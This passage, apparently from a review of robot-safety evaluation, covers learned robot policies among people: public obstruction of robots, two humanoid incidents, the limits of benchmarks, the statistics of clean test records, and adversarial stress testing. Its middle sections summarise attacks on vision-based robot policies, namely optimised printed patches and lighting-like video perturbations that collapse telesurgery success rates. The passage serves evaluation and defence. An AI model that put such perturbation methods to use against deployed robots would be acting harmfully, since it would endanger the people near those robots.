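Caution does not always make a robot safer either. In PopNavShift, the controller that pulls aside early timed out in 13% of runs, more often than the other two controllers. It also hit pedestrians most often, in 5.4% of runs compared with 2.6% and 2.1%. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a robot's arm is holding hot tea over somebody's lap.

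The box-carrying robot that stopped because of a human across the road looked much the same, but its path was clear and it had no good reason to stop. An engineer who sees only a stationary robot can't tell which fault it has. This matters because better predictions of how people make room would help the first robot but not the second.

### People who obstruct robots on purpose

Anyone who notices that a robot stops for people can take advantage of this. In *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Anderson and Shumailov pointed out that delivery robots and self-driving cars give way to aggressive humans, so protesters such as delivery drivers afraid for their jobs "might just walk in front" of them. They also mentioned that angry citizens in California and Arizona had obstructed self-driving cars, slashed their tyres or thrown rocks at them. Other people had covered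 security robots with tarpaulins or smeared sauce over their sensors.

Such hostility has continued. People across the United States have kicked, beaten and defaced delivery robots, according to The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026). In October 2026, The Star's *A woman was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (2026) reported on a protester in Pennsylvania who blocked a pavement robot until the police stepped in.

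These cases show that some members of the public will act against robots, and designers should take that into account. But they provide little evidence about learned policies. A kick damages the machine whatever software it runs, and a robot that stops for a protester is doing what its makers intended. Sauce on a camera is more relevant because it changes what a policy observes, but it is tampering with a sensor.

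In the most relevant story Anderson and Shumailov tell, the person meant no harm. Shumailov was walking near the Berkeley campus when he tried to pass a food-delivery robot. It suddenly accelerated and bumped into him, and it kept doing so however he tried to avoid it, until he stepped off the pavement. His movements may have caused the robot's behaviour, but this is one anecdote without logs from the robot, and a sensor fault or a remote operator's mistake would explain it equally well.

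Robots from different makers could disrupt each other in a similar way without anyone intending it. Two delivery robots that always give way might meet in a narrow passage and wait for each other indefinitely, although each behaves well among people. Anderson and Shumailov went further, expecting some designers to build machines that cheat other machines. Both are predictions, which are much weaker evidence than a documented breakdown between two companies' products.

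### What happened in the restaurant and the theme park?

Videos of two humanoid robot incidents in 2026 spread widely. In the first, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struck a table and scattered tableware. One employee tried to hold the robot back while apparently searching her phone for the controls, and two more came to help, according to Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*. The company denied that the robot had malfunctioned. WOWO's *AI Robot Incident Sends Tableware Flying at Restaurant* reports that staff had placed it too close to the table at a customer's request. The restaurant's management said that the robot's movements were programmed in advance, according to Bug's *Pretjerano rasplesanog humanoida jedva obuzdalo osoblje restorana u kojem je zabavljao goste*.

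If this account is right, the robot carried out a fixed dance in a space too small for it, and no observation misled it. A welding arm would do the same if somebody moved it outside its fence. The account comes from a company with an interest in how the story looks, but it fits the video, in which the robot keeps gesturing while people hold it.

In the second incident, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes the robot throwing punches to music in the middle of a crowd, then turning in a circle with its leg raised. The boy was standing within reach. He was not seriously hurt, and the park paused the show. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that his mother complained that staff reacted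 slowly.

Neither report gives a cause. The kick may have been part of a fixed routine, as the dance in Cupertino reportedly was, or an operator may have triggered it. A learned controller may have kept the robot balanced while a script chose the moves. We don't know whether the robot had any way to detect the boy or whether his position affected what it did. NDTV also describes a robot that fell over at a school sports day in Xinjiang a month earlier and then kicked out at the performers. NDTV says too many people nearby confused the robot and caused the fall. If so, this is the kind of failure at issue here, but the article names no source for the explanation, and a video can't confirm it.

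Mint reports that humanoid makers say they know of no one their robots have seriously hurt or killed. This is mildly reassuring at best, since few humanoids work close to the public yet.

### Altered images and printed patches

Much of the research on attacks against robot policies concerns camera images. An attacker may alter the image before it reaches the policy, or print a pattern and leave it in the scene, which requires only access to the room. A printed pattern is closer to natural behaviour than an altered image is, because it is physically possible and involves no tampering with sensors. But the pattern is designed by optimisation, and nobody is likely to produce the same one by accident.

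Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, placed such patterns under objects that simulated robot arms had to handle. The most damaging pattern reduced one policy's success rate from 95.5% to 32.5%. The control condition, a random pattern that nobody had optimised, is more relevant to people who mean no harm. It reduced the same policy's success rate to 62.25%, so more than half of the drop came from the presence of an unfamiliar pattern. A boldly patterned tray might have a similar effect on the tea robot. Policies differ a lot, however. Another policy's success rate fell only from 99% to 92.25% with the random pattern, but to about 37% with the optimised one.

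A telesurgery study tested both deliberate attacks and random noise. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 620 trials on a physical surgical robot. Three learned policies controlled the robot as it picked up pieces of foam or pushed a needle through artificial tissue. The attacker had access to the policy and altered the video stream. On average, the attacks cut the success rate from about 72% to 11%. Random noise had little effect.

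One type of attack imitated the changes in brightness and contrast that adjusting a lamp might cause. It reduced the success rate to zero in eleven of the twelve combinations of policy, task and attack goal, and to 10% in the other. Nine students who watched recordings of the foam task took about five seconds on average to notice anything wrong with the robot's behaviour. By then, the gripper was about 4 centimetres off course.

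The experiment doesn't show that a flickering lamp could do the same, because the attack computed a new change for every image, using a network trained against the policy. A lamp has no such connection to the policy. The designers also penalised changes that did not look like lighting, but did not forbid them. A better test of the natural case would apply ordinary changes in brightness of about the same size, chosen at random. Jin and colleagues' random control used faint noise instead. The result shows that natural-looking changes can carry a damaging signal, but not how often natural changes do.

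### Are trained adversaries too unrealistic to matter?

The results in the humanoid games may be correct but not matter for real robots. The opponents in those games trained against the policy for 20 million timesteps, and visitors to a care home won't do anything similar. If people never behave in the way that makes a policy fail, the failure won't harm anyone.

The expected harm from a behaviour is the probability that somebody behaves that way, times the probability that the policy then fails, times the severity of the result. Training an adversary gives information about only the second factor. The sceptic is therefore right that a blocker winning 86% of episodes doesn't show how many accidents to expect per year.

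But the first factor need not be tiny for a large fleet. Suppose one passer-by in 100,000 happens to move in a way that makes a robot fail. A robot that meets 500 people a day would encounter such a person about every 200 days, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would encounter five a day. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and nobody has good data to replace it. People can also copy a trick they didn't discover themselves, as human players did with the strategy that beats KataGo. The simulated pedestrians who rushed or walked straight ahead caused many collisions without any training.

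When a task involves cooperation, an adversary's success does not prove that a policy is defective. The humanoid games were zero-sum, so a policy that an opponent could exploit was not playing optimally. In traffic, however, everyone gains when road users give way to each other. The best policy for ordinary traffic will brake for a pedestrian who steps out, so an adversary rewarded for delaying the car would succeed by stepping out repeatedly.

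This objection is correct, and it calls for a better measure than the adversary's success. One candidate is avoidable loss. If J(π, h) is the expected score of policy π when the person behaves according to h, then

L(π, h) = max J(π*, h) − J(π, h),

where the maximum runs over all possible policies π*. If somebody stands in the only doorway, no policy can get through, so L is close to zero and the robot is not at fault. By contrast, the box-carrying robot lost more than 7 points that a sensible policy would have kept. The humanoid runner's loss was avoidable too, since masking its view of the opponent removed nearly all of it.

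Avoidable loss is still too strict in some cases. If a pedestrian keeps pretending to step into the road but never does, a policy that knew this would drive on, so L counts every stop as a loss. A real car cannot know this and should brake. It therefore helps to separate delay from injury. When strangers can make a robot late, the delay is often a reasonable result of its caution. It is not acceptable for them to be able to make a robot fall on someone or spill hot tea over them, and the argument from cooperation is weak in such cases.

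### Learned policies on hardware among people

Very little of the evidence comes from the situation that matters most, a real robot among people who mean no harm. Only three of the experiments described so far tested how a learned policy on a physical robot responded to people moving around it. In one of them, the touchdown game with the four-legged robot, the person was an opponent.

Pohland and colleagues ran another test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot. They compared the original policy with their improved one as people crossed the robot's path, passed it, were overtaken by it, stood still or stopped walking. Standing and stopping counted as unfamiliar because the simulated pedestrians in training never stopped moving. In both of these cases, the robot kept farther from people with the improved policy than with the original. They did not test more erratic pedestrian movements,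 such as zigzagging, because the robot processed images slowly and its camera had a narrow field of view.

Yao and colleagues tested their policy outdoors on a small wheeled robot, without further training, and report that it behaved safely in sparse and dense crowds. They leave larger trials, with measures such as how often a human has to intervene, to future work. They also list missed detections of people as a limitation, a problem the robot never faced in simulation.

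Trials like these are slow, expensive and ethically difficult. The people most likely to expose a failure, such as running children and frail residents who may stumble, are also the ones researchers can least justify putting near a robot whose failures they do not yet understand.

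## Why does a high benchmark score say little about safety among people?

Trials among people are slow and risky, so developers mostly judge robot policies by benchmarks. These are fixed sets of tasks that anyone can run, usually in simulation, and they have made policies much easier to compare. But most benchmarks contain no people, and their main result, the success rate, leaves out much of what a care home would want to know.

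### What a benchmark measures

LIBERO, a widely used benchmark, is typical. A simulated arm on a tabletop follows written instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each. The simulator starts every rollout from one of many possible arrangements of the objects, and a program then checks whether the robot reaches the goal before time runs out. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how policies encode their actions, averages these yes-or-no outcomes over 500 rollouts per suite. If y_i is 1 when rollout i succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

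p̂ = (y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n) / n.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formally models test situations as independent draws from a distribution of environments, so a benchmark score estimates the policy's average result over that distribution. If none of those environments contains a person, the score gives no direct information about how the policy behaves around people.

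The yes-or-no check can also be wrong. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of the 200 scenarios in one benchmark registered a success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. Readers often have no way to spot such problems. According to *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), papers commonly report a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

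### Successful but unsafe

A tea robot that knocks into a resident still scores a success if it delivers the cup. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often robots succeed at a task while behaving unsafely on existing benchmarks. They ran 18 VLAs on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks or the success checks. They recorded forces, positions and angles at every step and scored each rollout's safety afterwards.

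Each safety requirement is a formula in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a quantity behaves over time. The limit on contact force is

G_[0,T] (F(t) < 200 N),

where F(t) is the largest contact force at time t, T is the end of the rollout, and G means "at every moment from 0 to T". The formula also yields a margin, which is the smallest gap between the force and the limit during the rollout:

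ρ = min (200 − F(t)).

A rollout with a peak force of 150 newtons has a margin of 50, and one with a peak of 201 newtons has a margin of −1. A rollout counts as safe if none of its margins is negative.

Three of the eight kinds of requirement limit contact forces. The other five forbid pushing a nearby object by 5 millimetres or more, tilting a carried object by 15 degrees or more, letting it slip, overloading a joint, and the arm hitting itself. Fan and colleagues apply a requirement only where it makes sense. For example, they drop the tilt limit when the task is to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

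The success-but-unsafe rate is the share of all rollouts that reach the goal and break at least one requirement. It treats a contact of 201 newtons like one of 500, so Fan and colleagues add a severity index. For a peak force above the limit, the depth of the violation is

d = min(1, (F_max − 200) / 200),

which gives 0.005 for 201 newtons, 0.5 for 300, and 1 for anything from 400 upwards. The other requirements have similar scales, except that any collision of the arm with itself counts as 1. Each rollout receives the depth of its worst violation, or zero if it was safe, and the index is the average over all rollouts.

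Fifteen of the 18 policies on LIBERO succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts, yet 18% to 28% of those policies' rollouts were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful rollouts broke a requirement. Some examples:

| Policy | Benchmark | Success | Safe | Successful but unsafe | Severity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | LIBERO | 97.6% | 82.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 |
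| GR00T-N1.7 | LIBERO | 94.2% | 72.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 |
| OpenVLA-7B | LIBERO | 69.4% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 0.174 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | RoboCasa-365 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% | 0.233 |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | RoboCasa-365 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 0.255 |

Xiaomi's policy succeeds almost twice as often as GigaWorld's but is no safer, and nearly half of its extra successes are unsafe. OpenVLA-7B has the lowest rate of successful but unsafe rollouts of any policy on LIBERO, largely because many of its unsafe rollouts also failed. This rate therefore makes policies that often fail look safer than they are, so it is best read alongside the share of safe rollouts.

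Success is some evidence of safety. Across the rollouts of all 18 policies on LIBERO and four of the nine policies on the kitchen tasks, 58% of failed rollouts broke a requirement, compared with 22% of successful ones.

The percentages depend heavily on the limits Fan and colleagues chose. On average, 46% of the successful kitchen rollouts were unsafe, but this falls to 26% with a force limit of 500 newtons and rises to 71% with a limit of 100. Many violations on LIBERO lasted only one step, a twentieth of a second, and the simulator does not model such brief impacts very accurately. But when Fan and colleagues counted only forces that stayed above the limit for at least two steps, 10% to 22% of rollouts were still unsafe for the fifteen high scorers. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout of every policy broke a requirement, which suggests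 a problem with the task or the rule rather than with any one policy.

A more basic limitation is that none of these scenes contains a person. Fan and colleagues took the 200-newton limit from a technical specification on contact between collaborative robots and human bodies, but they apply it to contact with furniture and objects. A hard push against a cabinet may hurt nobody, and a robot that met all eight requirements could still drive into a resident it had failed to notice. The results on tilting are more directly relevant to the tea robot. In the kitchen tasks with a tilt limit, robots exceeded it in 47% of rollouts, typically for almost three seconds at a time. The simulator doesn't measure spills, so we don't know how much tea the robots would have spilled.

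Fan and colleagues also ran a small test in which a real robot arm had to put packages in a box. They judged two of the requirements from video. Of 26 successes, four were unsafe because the package slipped or fell early and happened to land in the box. They then used their safety labels to train a policy further, which made it safer in simulation.

### People who follow a script

Newer benchmarks do put people in the scene. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds two such suites on top of LIBERO. In the human-interaction suite, the robot works alongside a simulated person. In the hand-avoidance suite, it must steer around a human hand holding an object in mid-air. Any collision or other safety violation ends the rollout and counts as a failure, so only rollouts without a violation can count as successes.

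Each suite has three levels with five tasks per level. Cui and colleagues first trained eight VLAs on their own collision-free demonstrations, which came from the first two levels only. They ran ten trials per task and averaged the results over three training runs. The success rates of five of the policies were as follows:

| Policy | Interaction: standard | Interaction: person and objects shifted | Interaction: reworded instructions | Hand: still | Hand: moving | Hand: unfamiliar pose and object |
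|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 83.3% | 55.3% | 58.7% | 51.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7% | 85.3% | 73.3% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 50.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0% | 80.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% | 50.7% | 42.7% |
| π0 | 26.0% | 30.0% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| OpenVLA | 4.0% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 20.7% | 0.0% |

π0.5, which scored 96.6% on the ordinary LIBERO suites in Fan and colleagues' tests, completes little more than half of the tasks near a hand. Most of its failures there are not collisions, however. With unfamiliar hands, π0.5 collided in 10% of rollouts, so in almost 39% it failed for some other reason. Cui and colleagues found that policies often stall, wander until time runs out, or pick up the wrong object. A conventional motion planner with full knowledge of the scene completed 87% of these tasks without a single collision, so they are mostly feasible.

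Neither suite tests how a policy handles people who behave unexpectedly. The hardest level of the interaction suite changes the wording of the instruction but not what the person does. Moving hands follow a straight line or a circle regardless of what the robot does. Seven of the eight policies scored higher with moving hands than with still ones, which suggests that the movement added little difficulty, although the tasks also differ between levels. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people lack the unpredictability of real ones.

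Zhou, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *HARP-Bench*, give the simulated person more to do. The person may hint at what the robot should do next, complete part of the job, pick up an object the robot needs, or work nearby. They tested two hand-built controllers with the same motor skills on 37 tasks. The controller that received information about the person's pose and activity succeeded in 99% of rollouts, compared with 48% for the one that did not. This is good evidence that a robot can be skilled with objects and still do badly because it lacks information about what a person is doing.

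The learned policies did far worse than either controller. The best of the four, π0, succeeded in 19% of rollouts. All four scored zero on "Deliver to Human", one of the closest tasks in these benchmarks to handing someone a cup of tea. Most of the learned policies' failures were in handling objects and recovering from mistakes, so a low score in a scene with people doesn't mean the people caused it. ACT, an imitation-learning method, had the lowest collision rate, at 10%, even though it succeeded only about half as often as π0. The simulated people also follow scripts. The position of the robot's gripper triggers some of their actions, but they don't keep adjusting to the robot as a real person would.

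### How much can a clean record prove?

Suppose a benchmark did contain realistic people and a policy completed every rollout without harming any of them. What could we conclude about the policy's failure rate?

Let p be the unknown probability of a failure in one run, the same for every run, and let the runs be independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, a clean record would have been surprising, so we can reject that value of p with 95% confidence. The largest value that we cannot reject satisfies

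(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is the source of the 0.3% limit for the tea robot's 1,000 clean handovers. The table applies it to a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day, the figure that Rachman and colleagues use, counting each movement as one run:

| Clean runs | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
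|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 600 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 47,000 | 0.006% | about 0.6 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The first two rows are realistic test sizes. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute uses 50 rollouts per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. Epoch AI reports that the same institute compared two kinds of policy over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated rollouts, a very large study for the field. Even if all 47,000 simulated rollouts had been clean, supporting a one-in-a-million claim would have required more than 60 times as many.

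Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one in a million encounters takes about three million encounters without a failure. A robot that meets 500 people a day would need more than 16 years to collect them. A fleet of 1,000 would need only six days, but the maker would then be testing the robots on the public. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million encounters, because the upper limit on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters.

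Many published results are imprecise. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, according to the intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). NVIDIA calculates that a 90% success rate over 70 rollouts has a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%.

These calculations are optimistic because they assume that the runs are independent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that robot trials may not be independent, since they may share a set-up or an operator, or run on without a break. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the related point that support for a claim that a robot can handle unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of rollouts. The same reasoning should hold for people. Suppose ten volunteers each take 30 cups of tea from the robot and nothing goes wrong. If the success of a handover depends largely on the person's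 habits, the test contains closer to ten independent observations than 300. Ten observations without a failure can't rule out that the robot would fail with about a quarter of the population.

The evidence also applies only to the version that was tested. *Physical AI* notes that even changing how often the policy acts, or how much of the past it observes, alters the system under evaluation. A maker that updates its policy every month can't simply add up the clean runs from all versions.

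### The average partner and the worst one

A benchmark score is an average, so a rare kind of person barely affects it. Let q(h) be the share of encounters that involve people who behave in way h, and f(h) the probability that the policy fails with them. The average failure rate is

f̄ = Σ q(h) · f(h).

Every term in the sum is at least zero, so no single term can exceed the total, and f(h) ≤ f̄ / q(h). This bound is all we can learn about any one group from the average. If the average failure rate is 1% and one visitor in 100 uses a walking frame, the robot could fail with every visitor who uses one. A test of 300 encounters with randomly chosen visitors would include no one from this group about 5% of the time, and a test with healthy volunteers would always leave the group out.

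*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated benchmark of human-robot collaboration, reports results separately for three kinds of partner. The best policies succeeded in 53% of rollouts with a person who showed them what to do and 50% with a person who worked with them. With an intruder who disrupted the task, all three policies tested succeeded in only 10%. If one partner in 20 were an intruder and the rest were collaborators, the best policy's average would be 48%, only two percentage points below its score without intruders.

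The intruder is also not the worst possible partner, because Liu and colleagues chose the disruptions in advance, without reference to the policy, and used the same ones for every policy. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out people who notice what confuses a particular robot and do it again. The humanoid runner's average result against ordinary blockers would not have predicted how often it lost to the blocker that lay on the ground.

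The rule of three no longer applies once people adapt, because it requires the encounters in the test and in use to come from the same distribution. If people learn from the robot's behaviour, the distribution depends on the policy and on how long it has been in use. Suppose some teenagers visiting their grandmother discover that the tea robot backs away whenever someone waves a tray at it. They will keep doing it, and their friends will do it too. The robot's earlier months without a failure then put no bound on its future failure rate, however many encounters they included.

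A sensible aim is to search hard for partners who make the robot do avoidable harm, instead of sampling typical encounters. Limiting the failure rate with every possible partner is, taken literally, too strict a requirement, because nobody can prevent every accident with a person who is determined to cause one.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful for comparing policies fairly, because the policies can face the same tasks from the same starting positions. A laboratory that tests only its own robot in its own kitchen can't make such a comparison.

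Simulated tests are also cheap. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* puts the cost of its tests at $3.50 for 4.4 hours on a graphics processor. Fan and colleagues found that adding a requirement can take almost no extra time if the simulator has already recorded the relevant quantity. They checked 600 stored rollouts against a new limit on twisting forces, along with all the existing requirements, in 1.3 seconds.

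Benchmarks cost little to run, so developers can do regression testing, rerunning the same tests after every change to see whether something that used to work has broken. This may be the best argument for benchmarks in safety work, since developers retrain policies often and a new version can lose an ability without anyone noticing. But the tests need enough trials to detect a change. According to *Physical AI*, telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials per policy, and an audit of LIBERO results found that many reported improvements were not statistically significant. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reduces the number of trials by checking the evidence as it comes in and by using more detailed measures than pass or fail.

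A bad score is also much stronger evidence than a good one. In Cui and colleagues' safety tests, π0.5 collided in 76% of rollouts and OpenVLA-OFT in 80% before either was trained on the team's demonstrations. With results like these, a developer can easily rule a policy out for a day room without putting any residents near the robot.

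## How are dangerous situations searched for before deployment?

Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, is a deliberate search for the rare harmful situations that a benchmark can miss. A developer can do most of it in simulation, before the robot is near a resident. It is very good at finding failures but much worse at showing that none are left. Finding a failure also does not show how often it would occur in use.

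### Testing as an optimisation problem

Let x describe a situation, such as where the objects stand or how a visitor walks. The tester looks for

x* = arg max H(π, x), with x in X,

where H(π, x) is the expected harm when the fixed policy π runs in situation x, and X is the set of situations that the tester accepts as realistic. Training an adversary against the humanoid runner was a search of this kind, with the opponent's policy as x. For the tea robot, x might be a visitor's path across the day room, H the amount of tea that lands on somebody, and X all paths at a walking pace.

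H should be a graded score. If it is 1 when somebody gets hurt and 0 otherwise, almost every situation scores 0 and nothing indicates where to search next. The smallest distance between the hot cup and a person is more useful because it shrinks gradually as the search gets closer to an accident. The margins of signal temporal logic, which Fan and colleagues used to score rollouts, can also provide a graded score. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) uses these margins to decide where to search more closely, and recommends a targeted study of edge cases when the worst violation of a rule is far more severe than the average one.

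The limits placed on X, the set of scenarios searched, largely determine whether the failures found are relevant. Without limits, the search would soon return unrealistic cases, such as a robot spilling tea because a wardrobe fell on it. But a program can only partly check realism. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) contains 8,000 test cases in which something may change while the robot works, such as an obstacle appearing in its path. Its automated checks confirm that each scene is stable and that the objects are visible, but not that the scene would look natural to a person or that the robot could still complete the task. The second gap is more serious because a failure found in such a scene may have been unavoidable.

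### Looking for the most likely failure

The aviation industry faced a version of this problem before robotics did. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. They wanted to know how two or three simulated aircraft could come dangerously close even though the system was working. But a search can nearly always reach some failure. An oncoming car can swerve into your lane at the last moment, for example, and no driver could do anything about it. Lee and colleagues therefore searched for the most likely failure:

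maximise p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · … , subject to the last state being a failure.

Here s_t is the state of the simulation at step t, x_t is a disturbance such as a gust of wind or another vehicle's manoeuvre, and p is a model of how likely each disturbance is.

A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and receives the reward ln p(x_t | s_t) at each step. If the run ends in a failure, it also receives a fixed bonus. If not, it loses points in proportion to how far the aircraft stayed apart. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent with the highest total has found the most likely path to a failure. Suppose a visitor reaches for the tea robot's cup, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the model, and otherwise behaves normally. That adds ln 0.001, or about −6.9, to the agent's total. A visitor who changes direction ten times, with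 a probability of 1 in 10 each time, adds 10 · ln 0.1, or about −23. If both runs end with tea in someone's lap, the first scores higher.

The method suits learned policies because it does not require access to their inner workings. The ACAS X prototypes were compiled software with hidden internal state, so the agent only set the simulator's random seeds and observed the result. Lee and colleagues also built a version that runs two systems side by side and looks for situations where one fails and the other does not, which a maker could use for regression testing.

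*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning reached more likely failures than the older tree search, with less computation. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the search tended to find unavoidable accidents and to keep finding the same type, and corrects for this by building knowledge about driving into the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out another weakness, which is that an agent rewarded for likely behaviour may learn to do only likely things and never reach a failure.

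### Pedestrians who behave like people

Some researchers ignore how likely a pedestrian's behaviour is and train a simulated pedestrian to get hit. In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling* (Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2023), the pedestrian's reward increases with the force of the collision. The car travels at 7 metres per second and brakes only when the pedestrian is on the road and within 10 metres. The trained pedestrian stays on the pavement until the car is close, steps out, and in the last moments walks straight at it. This exposes the car's failure to account for people on the pavement. But few real pedestrians try to be hit as hard as possible, so the severity of these collisions is a poor guide to what would happen on a street.

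*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (Wang, Dogar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated pedestrians that follow COMMOTIONS, a model of how people perceive an approaching car, decide whether to cross, and start walking. Each simulated pedestrian has their own settings, and the same pedestrian doesn't always make the same decision. An earlier study found that the model's crossings matched those of real people in a driving and walking simulator.

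Wang and colleagues created 100 simulated pedestrians and, for each one, varied only the timing of an encounter with a car at a zebra crossing to find the closest call. They measured closeness as the time between one party passing the point where their paths cross and the other passing it. The search had 60 runs per pedestrian and could start the encounter with the car 6 to 18 seconds away. It found gaps below 1.5 seconds, the study's threshold for danger, for 8 of the 100 pedestrians, and the shortest was 1.05 seconds. Even these eight had close calls only some of the time. Most of the short gaps occurred when the encounter started with the car 6 to 10 seconds away.

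Wang and colleagues then asked what happens if a developer tunes a car against different kinds of pedestrian. They adjusted one setting, the distance at which the car starts an emergency stop, using three sets of cases of equal size. One contained the close calls, another contained simulated people with random timing, and the last contained a "jaywalker" from earlier work who may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. They tested every version of the car on the 100 human-like pedestrians, each at their worst timing:

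| Cases used for tuning | Shortest gap | Average gap | Runs with sharp braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (default setting) | 1.05 s | 2.48 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Close calls with human-like pedestrians | 1.80 s | 4.96 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Human-like pedestrians, random timing | 1.23 s | 5.32 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 1.62 s | 5.52 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

In this experiment, tuning against the unrealistic jaywalker made the car brake too early and too hard. This made the ride slower and less comfortable, but the car still kept every gap above the safety threshold. The results may overstate the advantage of tuning against close calls rather than random timing, because those close calls were also among the 100 test cases. The study used a simple rule-based car on an empty road, so it is a proof of concept for the pedestrian model and provides little evidence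 about learned policies.

Testing only with realistic pedestrians is also risky, because a model that reproduces how attentive adults cross a road may never produce a child running after a ball. In the same study, human-like pedestrians had no collisions in an initial comparison, while the simulator's built-in pedestrian, which hardly responds to traffic, had several. A tester who used only the human-like model would have missed collisions with inattentive pedestrians.

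### Putting a hazard where the arm usually goes

A search can also change the scene without including people. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a single hazardous or fragile object to tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and looks for a position in which the robot mishandles it. It does not change the instruction or tamper with the camera image.

Zhang and colleagues start from ordinary rollouts, in which the position, speed and grip of the robot's hand are recorded. They apply a set of rules to these records to find the places where the hand usually travels, where it grasps things, and where it moves back and forth. They then choose a violation to provoke and a suitable object, and put the object in one of these places, because a policy may treat an object placed elsewhere as clutter and ignore it. They use a stand-in policy to check that the violation can occur and that the task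 is still possible.

Next they run the policy under test. If the violation doesn't occur, they find the relevant point x* on the hand's path. For a collision, this is the point where the hand came closest to the object, and for a wrong grasp, it is the nearest point where the gripper closed. They move the object towards it:

p_new = p + α · (x* − p) / |x* − p|,

where p is the object's position and α is 1 centimetre. The object moves only horizontally, and the step is halved for as long as it would leave the object overlapping something else. They repeat this up to ten times, so the object ends up at most 10 centimetres from where it started. The search needs no access to the policy's network.

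Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs:

| Policy | Violation triggered by the search | Task completed despite the hazard | Violation when the scene was run once more |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.9% | 39.1% | 45.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.5% | 44.7% | 70.5% |
| VLA-Adapter | 89.9% | 48.4% | 64.3% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 91.6% | 45.3% | 69.5% |
| π0 | 93.2% | 54.6% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 | 95.5% | 62.1% | 59.3% |

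The last column comes from a separate experiment on reusing scenes. Its figures are lower, probably because the headline rates count a violation at any stage of the search, which gives the policy up to ten chances to fail. The lower figures are still very high, and they are a better guide to how dangerous a particular scene is.

A policy might fail in these scenes because the strange object confuses it so much that it stops doing the task, as the box-carrying robot did. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues sorted the unsafe rollouts by what else the robot did. In all but a small share, it completed the task or at least handled one of the right objects. This is good evidence that the policies were still attempting the task, although touching one relevant object is a weak test of that. In one group of scenes, every policy went for the hazard instead of the object it should have picked up,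 and none ever completed the task.

Those scenes also show that the method differs in practice from its formal definition. The definition requires the policy itself to keep succeeding at the task, but the search preserves only the weaker condition that some safe way of doing the task remains. The weaker condition is arguably the right one for safety, since it means the harm was avoidable. However, Zhang and colleagues mostly infer that a safe way remains from the fact that they moved only one object, and do not demonstrate a safe solution for each final scene.

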